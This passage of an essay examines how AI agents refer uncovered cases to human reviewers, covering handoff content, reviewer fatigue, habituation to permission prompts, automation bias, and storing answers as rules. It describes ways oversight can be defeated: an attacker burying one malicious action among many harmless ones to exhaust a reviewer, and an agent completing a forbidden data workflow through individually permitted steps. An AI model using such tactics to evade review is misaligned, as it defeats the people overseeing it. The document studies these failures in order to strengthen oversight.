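Finally, the question can be too narrow. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and a "No" could mean that the vehicle is some other kind of bus, that its lights are off, or that the assistant could not see them. The car would need to check something different in each case, but it receives only one word. Waymo also matches each request with an assistant certified for that type of question, so a car that misclassifies its problem may reach someone trained for a different one.

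### Choosing what to send

A rule that covers a case also specifies which facts matter. For the quote rule, these are the size of the order and the number of quotes. When no rule covers a case, the agent has to decide for itself which facts to send the reviewer. It will tend to choose facts that fit its own reading of the problem, so if that reading is wrong, those facts will probably mislead the reviewer in the same way.

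Suppose the purchasing agent sends the duty manager this message: "Cooling pump failed. One supplier can deliver tonight. May I order on a single quote?" He can answer in five seconds and will probably say yes. A fuller package might contain the following:

- The pump stopped at 7:40 p.m. Nobody has inspected it.
- At the current rate of warming, the stock will spoil at about 3 a.m.
- Company policy requires three quotes for an order of this size.
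- One supplier can deliver a pump by midnight for $18,000. The offer expires at 9 p.m.
- A second supplier is closed, and a third cannot deliver before Monday.
- The agent has not checked the warranty, whether a repair is possible, or whether another cold store has space.
- If nobody answers by 8:50 p.m., the agent will not order, but will ask the supplier to extend the offer.

The list of things the agent has not checked could change the decision. The manager may know that the cold store across the yard is half empty, in which case staff can move the stock tonight and the company can collect its three quotes on Monday. If he had seen only the short message, he would have approved an unnecessary exception.

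But an agent that has misread the situation may not think to mention other cold stores. The company could give it a checklist for purchasing questions, which would help with common omissions. People write checklists in advance, though, just as they write rules, so some cases will fall outside the checklist too. The reviewer also needs a way to find out what the agent left out, such as access to the original records or the phone number of someone on site.

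A second program could look for what the agent left out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test for such programs, built from real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The program is given the record without the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have confirmed, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The reference answers also name the smallest set of evidence that would have been enough. Since every example comes from a user's objection, the test leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed, and those are arguably where a reviewer most needs help.

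### Cases that pass through several agents

In a large company, the purchasing agent may know about the pump only from other agents. A monitoring agent reports that the temperature is rising and the pump is not responding. A maintenance agent tells the purchasing agent that the pump has failed, and the purchasing agent tells a coordinating agent that it needs a replacement. The coordinating agent then asks the manager to approve an order. Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the manager never learns that the pump had only stopped responding, possibly because a circuit breaker tripped.

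Suppose the manager needs five facts, and each handover preserves a given fact 90% of the time. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five facts survive is 59% (0.9⁵) after one handover and 12% (0.9²⁰) after four. Even if each handover preserves a given fact 99% of the time, the chance that all five survive four handovers is only 82%.

Losses at successive handovers are probably not independent. A detail that one agent considers unimportant will often seem unimportant to the next, especially if both run on the same model, so the first handover may cause most of the loss and later ones less than the formula predicts. Doubt, however, can keep shrinking with each handover, because each agent can turn "probably" into something slightly firmer.

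Better summaries help only a little when the chain is long. It works better if each agent passes on the original record with its own message, so that the manager's package can draw on what the monitoring agent measured. The number of handovers then matters much less. For this, the manager needs access to every agent's records, which is harder when some of the agents belong to other companies.

### What people notice in agents' records

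Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each. All three used Magentic-UI, a research system that displays the agent's plan, its actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. They and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. Overall, 16 of 31 results were wrong, even though the employees were familiar with agents and could inspect everything the agent had done. Many found the records long and repetitive.

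The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task for participants who had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Handoff packages carry the same risk, since a clear account of the agent's reasoning can persuade a reviewer without helping her check it.

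The third study introduced a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study was small, so these estimates are rough, but a display that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

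Zhang and colleagues had 14 participants check an agent's work with live copies of the web pages the agent had relied on, with its searches and filters still in place. This reduced the time and the effort that participants reported needing. The comparison covers only tasks participants completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether they catch more errors this way.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews similar research. In one interview study, 17 developers said they checked agents' work by sampling parts of it and using rules of thumb. Another study compared ways of overseeing agents that use a computer, and found that the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

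All of this concerns people checking work that might have been fine. A reviewer who receives a referral knows there is a problem and has a specific question to answer, so she may well read more carefully. But the aquarium task had a correct answer that participants could have calculated, while a question about an uncovered case may not have one.

### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence that the format of a handoff matters. When doctors change shifts, the departing doctor briefs the incoming one about each patient. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) describes a standard format called I-PASS, which was introduced for trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis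 by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The better format did not noticeably lengthen the spoken handoffs, which took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. The rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients had become easier to treat. But the hospitals also trained their doctors and observed their handoffs, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the format.

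The biggest obstacle to applying I-PASS to agents is that an agent may not know what matters in the uncovered case it refers. A doctor at the end of a shift usually understands her patients, so I-PASS can help by reminding her to pass on what she knows. A reminder can't help an agent that lacks that understanding.

The receiver's synthesis could transfer well, though. The agent would repeat back how it understood the answer. The Waymo car could have replied, "I will treat this vehicle as not a school bus and drive past it. Correct?" The assistant would then have seen what the "No" was about to cause. The exchange would have taken a few more seconds while the car was already stopped.

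### A proposed standard

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a detailed format for referrals. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force has not adopted it, and the version of 10 June 2026 expires on 10 December 2026.

In Sato's design, a program separate from the agent pauses the work, then builds and signs the request. The request contains:

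- the condition that triggered it
- the agent's goal, its stated confidence and the action it wants to take
- the current state of whatever it is working on, and what it could do next if the reviewer approves
- an ordered list of people to ask, with a time limit for each

If a policy triggered the request, the reviewer can also look up why that policy requires a human decision. She can approve the request, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent, end the task or defer the decision.

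A separate program sends the request, so the agent cannot suppress it, and the signature lets recipients detect later changes. Neither safeguard protects against omissions in what the agent reported beforehand. The confidence figure also comes from the agent, and Sato warns that a poorly calibrated model may assign high confidence to a situation that needs a person. A reviewer should probably give the figure little weight.

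The summary of the current state is supposed to let people decide without access to the full record, but in an unforeseen case it may leave out facts they need. The draft requires an itemised package of evidence, with sources, when the agent has observed a possible legal violation or serious harm, but not for every referral. The basic request does not require the agent to state what it did not check or when it observed each fact. In the pump case, the manager would learn about the order and the quote rule, but would learn about the half-empty cold store only if the company added this to an optional field.

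### The cost of a fuller package

A longer package takes longer to read, and a busy queue magnifies the delay. In the earlier example, 12 reviewers spent six minutes on each case and the mean wait was about 1.35 minutes. If fuller packages add one minute to every case, the mean wait rises to almost 19 minutes, because the reviewers are then busy 97% of the time. The company would need 14 reviewers to bring the wait back to where it was.

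Whether the extra minute is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If an extra minute per case prevents two wrong answers in every 100 cases, each prevented mistake takes 50 minutes of reviewer time. That is little time to spend if the mistake would spoil a cold store full of fish, but a lot if it would only send a clumsy email. More material does not always help, either. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which additional explanations took up people's time without making their decisions more accurate.

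A company can reduce review time and waits by putting the question, the deadline and the unchecked facts on the first screen, with the records one click away. If reviewers open the records in one case out of five, and this takes an extra minute, the average case takes 6.2 minutes and the mean wait is only about two minutes. But a misleading first screen may give the reviewer no reason to open the records. For high-stakes questions, the company should therefore require her to look at some original evidence, such as the camera video, before she answers.

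The company also has to give its reviewers time to look. Waymo measures its remote assistants on correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. The penalty gives assistants a reason to be careful, but one who rewinds the video before every answer will have a longer handling time than a colleague who relies on the first image and is usually right.

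## Reviewer fatigue and routine approval

Most requests are harmless, so an assistant that relies on its first impression is usually right, and a reviewer can stop examining cases for weeks without making a visible mistake. Reviewers approve bad requests for at least four reasons, though people tend to call all of them fatigue. They may be tired, be used to the prompt, rarely see a bad case, or trust the machine's suggestion. A break can help a tired reviewer, but not one who trusts the machine too much.

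### Tiredness over a shift

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found less fatigue than might be expected among 360 experts reading mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms later in a session. The share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, while the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to easier cases coming later.

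*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compared midday calls to a Swedish medical advice line taken by nurses who had worked all morning with those taken by colleagues who had just arrived. The morning nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual answer or to play safe by rating cases as more urgent, as would be expected if tiredness affected their decisions. The data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it did.

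Other studies do find more errors on long or busy shifts. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* reports that one US medical centre had 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. *Fatigue in radiology* cites a study of trainee doctors on shifts of more than ten hours. Their rate of major discrepancies was 1% until the last two hours, when it was 2%. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 2.9 million scans, which found more major discrepancies on longer shifts and with higher workloads.

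These findings may be compatible, because the mammography experts chose their own pace and breaks, whereas a doctor with 80 scans to read has less time for each one. Some apparent tiredness on a busy shift could be haste, and a referral queue that grows during the day would also make reviewers rush.

### Getting used to the prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

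The decline fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it, but it could also reflect tiredness or differences between the people who had long and short sessions. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought habits from other software. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result in support of an automatic reviewer it was about to make the default. The study is good evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without noticing it, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in their own projects.

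### Problems that hardly ever occur

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier.

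The radiologists knew that the sitting was an experiment, so the share of cancers was not the only difference. But that knowledge would most likely have made them less careful, since no patient depended on the result. Laboratory searches show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

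People who seldom see a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. This is sensible in ordinary life, where an apparent sighting of something rare is usually a mistake, but it makes a reviewer more likely to miss a request that should be refused. Although referred cases are supposed to be unusual, most of them may still deserve approval. If the right answer is "yes" 98 times in 100, requests that should be refused are still rare among the cases the reviewer sees.

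### Deference to the machine

Over-reliance on a machine's suggestion is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only about 46% of the time.

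A passed test can also act as a suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of this code passed automatic checks, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects that the checks had missed. In 79% of the cases where they overlooked a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. When code failed the checks, they readily noticed that something was wrong. Skilled Python programmers were better at finding the hidden defects, but frequent users of agents were not.

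A referral that ends with "Recommended: approve" invites the same deference. The agent could withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own answer, but she would then have to work out the case from scratch.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 post puts the figure at 97%. These high acceptance rates do not by themselves prove routine approval.

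Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 98%, which is a higher rate than Claude Code's users approve. A reviewer who refuses 2% of requests at random, without reading any, also approves 98% but stops fewer than one of the 20 bad requests on average.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything. But people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that they should have rejected more commands.

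Planted test cases provide much better evidence, because the company knows the right answer to each one. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted bad cases, their detection rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. An audit of 200 ordinary approvals may find only two or three bad ones, too few for a useful estimate.

Decision times can also reveal routine approval. A reviewer who answers a 300-word request in one second has not read it. A long decision time is less informative, since the reviewer may have stepped away. In the programming study, however, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

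Finally, the company can have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the first answer. Careful people should sometimes disagree on hard cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a language model to play reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer judged 87 of 125 agent actions safe, and the "cautious" one judged 45 safe. If two human reviewers approve nearly all the hard cases and never disagree about them, they probably aren't examining them.

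### Experiments on approving agents' actions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with other services. Each participant answered 20 questions, five of which included data that the task didn't require. No participant made the appropriate choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of them. Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little.

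When participants had marked an unnecessary item as necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as belief in the agent, but the participants could just as well have misunderstood the task. A less prominent but more informative result is that participants agreed to share an item about 38% of the time even when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary. Some may not have cared who saw it, but the result shows that people don't always refuse a request they know is unnecessary.

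Newer experiments have people supervise an agent's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless in isolation. For example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

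Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, on one of four displays:

| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

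Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. If the results carried over to 1,000 requests with 20 bad ones, replacing the short description with the consequence display would stop about six more bad requests. It would also block about 57 more good ones and take nearly five more hours of reviewers' time. But half of the volunteers' requests were bad, and people would probably miss a larger share of bad requests if they were rare.

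*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem in practice. A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

People might read prompts more carefully if they got fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three designs with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. In a third group, a model handled some actions automatically.

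The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked only 40% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything. Most of the rules were "ask" rules, so most of the excessive actions still reached a person. People approved two-thirds of those, compared with 40% in the other group.

Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, and people who set a "never" rule did not see the prompts it covered. Leaving those people out can't explain the whole gap. For instance, 19 of the 31 people with an "ask" rule for money approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Even if the other four people in the group had all refused it, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the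 risk, though the experiment did not test this.

Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake, since a user may be glad to have a lounge pass she never asked for. Likewise, the duty manager is entitled to permit things that the rules do not, so his approval of an unusual request shows poor review only if he would have refused it after examining it.

### When more referrals catch fewer bad cases

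The number of bad cases that reviewers stop depends on how many reach them and how many of those they recognise:

*bad cases caught = bad cases referred × detection rate*

Suppose agents refer 1,000 cases in a day, of which 20 are bad, and reviewers approve all the good ones. If the reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, they miss 12 bad cases instead of four. The approval rate rises only from 98.4% to 99.2%, so a manager who watches it would hardly notice that misses had tripled.

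Suppose the company refers only the 200 most suspicious cases, which include 15 of the 20 bad ones. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each case, and 7.5% of the cases are bad. If she detects 80% of the bad ones, she catches 12. If the company instead refers all 1,000 cases, she sees all 20 bad ones, but she has 29 seconds for each case and only 2% are bad. If her detection rate falls to 40%, she catches eight, four fewer than when she reviewed 200 cases.

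Referring all 1,000 is better only if her detection rate stays above 60%, since 60% of 20 is 12. In general, more referrals help as long as the number of bad cases referred grows by a larger factor than the detection rate shrinks. Referring the first few hundred suspicious cases will usually meet this condition, but referring more may not, because few of the additional cases are bad.

Turan simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 50 cases, the best policy referred 72% of the agent's actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action was referred.

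These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. The mammography experts showed no such decline over 200 cases, although they had no time limit. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but from a very low starting point. To set a referral rate, a company therefore needs to measure how its own reviewers' detection rate changes with volume, rather than rely on the simulation.

The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system referred 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack only started to work with about 100 harmless actions.

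### Remedies and what they cost

*Fewer prompts.* The calculation above and the finding that people miss rare targets are both reasons to refer fewer cases. However, Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. Referring fewer cases also means that some bad ones never reach a person, five of the 20 in the example. But if the company doesn't reduce the number of prompts, users may do so themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and some users had turned off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

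The evidence for ending long shifts sooner is better than the evidence for frequent breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of airport baggage screeners that found no difference in detection between people who worked for 20 minutes at a time and people who could continue for up to 60. In their own data, experts raised more false alarms just after a break, so frequent breaks could do some harm. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Shorter shifts require more staff and more handovers, and information can be lost in a handover.

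*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether planted targets keep people alert. Volunteers searched images for letters or for blurred discs that resembled tumours. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with discs, the volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They were no better at telling targets from non-targets than pairs of people without planted targets.

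Raising the share of bad cases from 2% to 44% would take about 750 planted cases for every 1,000 real ones, which is too expensive for most companies. Measuring the detection rate takes far fewer, and fifty planted cases would add 5% to the workload. But each planted case needs a known right answer, and a case the rules do not cover may not have one. The company would therefore have to plant requests that any careful reviewer should refuse, such as an order with a forged quote.

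Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice could explain part of the improvement. Reviewers may stay alert only briefly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

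Adding a second reviewer doubles the hours of review but can catch more bad cases. If two people each detect 40% of bad cases and miss them independently, together they miss 36%, or about seven out of 20, while one reviewer alone would miss 12. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the real gain can be much smaller, because when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. A second reviewer with different knowledge, or with access to the original records, should help more than a colleague who looks at the same screen.

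Requiring a written reason that takes 30 seconds would about double the work of a reviewer who spends 29 seconds on each case, and she could still just write "looks fine". If only approvals need a reason, she may also start refusing requests to save time. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the programming study, people were about equally confident about the defects they caught and those they missed, but they reported more thorough checking on the ones they caught. Asking reviewers what they checked is therefore probably more useful than asking how sure they are.

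*Limits on cases per hour.* The neuroradiology study supports a limit, though it comes from one hospital, and busy shifts may differ from quiet ones in other ways. A company that lowers the rate from 125 cases an hour to 25 needs five reviewers instead of one for the 1,000 cases. If this raises detection from 40% to 80%, the company spends four more hours of review for each additional bad case it catches. If it sets the limit without hiring anyone, cases will queue and some agents will reach their deadlines without an answer.

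### Who is responsible for nominal review

When a reviewer has 29 seconds for each case and approves a bad one, the record contains her name but may not show that the company chose the number of agents, designed the screen and set the target for handling time. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even when she had little control over what happened. The assistant who wrongly answered "No" in Austin would be easy to blame in this way.

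In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed system seem acceptable, so a government adopts it without fixing the flaws. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on that oversight.

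Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or reverse that output. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

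An agent that buys pumps would probably not count as high-risk. Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a modest requirement. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, and still missed most of the defects those checks had let through. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider can design for awareness without showing that reviewers catch anything.

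Defenders of human review can reply that imperfect review is still useful. A reviewer who detects 40% of bad cases still stops eight out of 20. The record lets an auditor find the others later, and a supplier who knows that a person may look at an order has some reason not to inflate the price. People can also intervene by interrupting an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

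This reply is sound if the company would have given its agents the same work without review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can stop scrutinising requests long before any failure becomes visible, and meanwhile the company may take the lack of failures as a reason to delegate more. Suppose the company would let its agents make only 500 risky decisions without review, of which 10 are bad. Because reviewers now check every decision, it allows 1,000, of which 20 are bad. If reviewers catch 40% of the bad decisions, 12 get through, two more than without review.

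## Turning answers into rules that other agents can use

Once the duty manager has let the purchasing agent order a pump on a single quote, the company has to decide what to do with his answer. It can use the answer once, in which case the next agent with a failed pump has to ask again. It can store the facts and the decision as a *precedent*, which agents must follow in sufficiently similar cases. Or it can write a new norm, such as "If refrigeration fails and the stock would spoil before a second quote could arrive, order on one quote, up to $20,000", and add it to every agent's norm base.

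An answer used for only one case can't do damage in others, but it doesn't save work on them either. Using it as a precedent saves work, but each agent must judge whether a failed generator is enough like a failed pump. A norm settles that question for the cases its author had in mind, but no wording clearly covers every case, so the norm will leave some uncovered. Precedents and norms also bind people other than the manager, so whoever owns the purchasing policy should probably approve them.

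### How much work sharing saves

As a text gets longer, new words keep appearing, but more and more slowly. Heaps' law describes this growth with a simple formula, and uncovered cases may well behave in the same way, with the common kinds turning up early and rare ones trickling in for years. If *n* is the number of uncovered cases that agents have met, the number of distinct kinds among them is

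*D*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^*β*,

where *K* and *β* are constants and *β* is normally between 0 and 1. If agents reuse answers, only the first case of each kind needs a person.

If *K* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, one agent that meets 10,000 uncovered cases will refer about 250 kinds. A hundred such agents meet a million cases. If they share answers, they will refer about 4,000 kinds, which is 16 times as many as one agent, because 100^0.6 is about 16. If each learns alone, they will refer about 25,000, or 100 times as many as one agent.

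When agents share rules, a company that doubles its agents adds only about 52% to its reviewers' work. The work also shrinks over time. The chance that the next case is of a new kind falls to 1.5% after 10,000 cases and 0.24% after a million, though it never reaches zero. If cases arrive at a steady rate, a quarter of the first year's questions come in the first five weeks.

These figures assume that all the agents draw on the same mix of cases. If a hundred agents do unrelated jobs, they share few kinds of case, and their total rises back towards 100 times that of a single agent. The figures also assume that one correct answer settles every later case of its kind, that agents recognise those cases, and that the answer never expires. The answer also has to reach the other agents before they meet the same question. In a blackout, hundreds of them may ask it before anyone replies.

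The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a company has to measure *β* in each setting where it uses agents. At 0.4, a hundred agents that share answers refer about six times as many kinds as one agent. At 0.8 they refer about 40 times as many, and at 1 sharing does not reduce the number of referrals. The company can estimate *β* roughly by counting the kinds after some number of cases and again after twice as many. A rise of 32% means that *β* is about 0.4, and a rise of 74% means about 0.8. The result depends on what people count as the same kind, so a team that treats every broken pump as a new question will measure a *β* close to 1.

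### Ripple-down rules

Experts often find it hard to state a general rule but easy to explain why one particular conclusion is wrong. Paul Compton, a computer scientist, devised a method called *ripple-down rules* that needs only the explanation. As *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) describes it, the system keeps its rules in a tree, and each rule has conditions and a conclusion. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

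1. The agent runs the pump order down the tree. The last rule whose conditions the order fully meets is the quote rule, so the conclusion is to get three quotes.
2. The manager disagrees. He wants the agent to order on one quote.
3. The system shows him the case that originally prompted the quote rule, say an order for warehouse shelves, and asks what is different now. He answers that the stock will spoil before a second quote can arrive.
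4. The system attaches this condition to the quote rule as an exception, with the new conclusion, and stores the pump order beside it.
5. Months later another pump fails, and the only supplier wants ten times the usual price. The tree's conclusion is to order. The manager disagrees again, compares the new case with the stored one, and picks out the price. The system adds an exception to the exception, under which the agent must ask him if the price is more than double the usual.

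A new exception applies only to cases that reach the rule above it, so it cannot change conclusions elsewhere in the tree. Checking the stated difference against the stored case catches some careless wording. If the manager had given "it is a cooling pump" as the difference in the last step, the first pump order would have matched too, and the system would have prompted him for a better one.

Such trees can become hard for people to read. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) presents one for analysing English questions, with exceptions nested five levels deep. One question passes through nine rules and gets its conclusion from the sixth. An employee who wanted to know the company's policy on single quotes would have to follow a chain of exceptions, in whatever order managers added them.

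Medical laboratories have used the method on a large scale. Beamtree (2023), which sells RippleDown, a system that adds clinical advice to patients' test results, describes its use on more than 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories used 185 separate sets of rules. The system passed 85.4% of the reports without a manual check, leaving people to check roughly 1.1 million, or about 500 a day for each laboratory.

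A report went to a person either because the system did not recognise the pattern of results or because the pathologist who wrote the rules wanted someone to check that pattern. An agent's reviewer could likewise require a check by answering "ask me every time". That answer saves no work, but it may be right for decisions the company does not want to hand over.

The 85.4% figure measures how often no one had to review a case, which is different from how often the advice was right. One weakness of the method is that an expert can correct only the conclusions she sees. The more cases pass without review, the longer a bad rule can survive, so somebody should still check a random sample of them.

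### Precedents for language models

Ripple-down rules work only if someone can state the relevant difference as a condition. A language model can instead read earlier cases and compare them with the new one. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen, 2023) tested this approach on decisions that depend on a community's standards, such as content moderation, using a procedure for people and a prompt for language models. Retrieving more past decisions helped, and so did making them binding.

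*Case Repositories* (2023) proposed creating a store of cases without waiting for them to happen. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers began with a few seed cases, asked experts which dimensions mattered, and had a language model vary the cases along those dimensions. For the pump, the dimensions might be the price, the hours left and the value of the stock, and the manager could decide a few dozen variations when work is quiet.

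*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that detailed examples can guide a model more specifically than an abstract principle, because it is hard to predict how a model will apply a principle to a new case. The paper presents this as a theoretical benefit, and its author has since joined the team's work. Examples can also mislead. If every single-quote order that the manager approved fell on a weekend, a model might conclude that the manager approved them because of the day. The variations help with this if they include changes to the day.

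### Judges who had to ask the lawmaker

Two European states once required their judges to refer doubtful questions of law, and both later dropped the requirement. Horst Klaus Locke's *The European Natural Law Codes* reports that in 1780 Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered a state commission, instead of judges, to resolve ambiguities in legislation. Frederick disliked lawyers. The year before, he had reversed a judgment against a miller and imprisoned the judges because he believed, possibly wrongly, that they had taken bribes.

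The Prussian code of 1794, with some 19,000 paragraphs, kept the commission. According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The General Law Code for the Prussian States*, a judge who was unsure what a law meant had to ask the commission, without naming the parties, and follow its answer, although the parties could still appeal. If he found no law at all, he decided the case himself from general principles and similar cases, and reported the gap to the chief of justice.

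The commission had to issue many volumes of supplementary rules, which still did not cover everything. Frederick had also wanted earlier court decisions to carry no weight, but judges kept following them. Prussia eventually dissolved the commission and gave judges the power to interpret the law.

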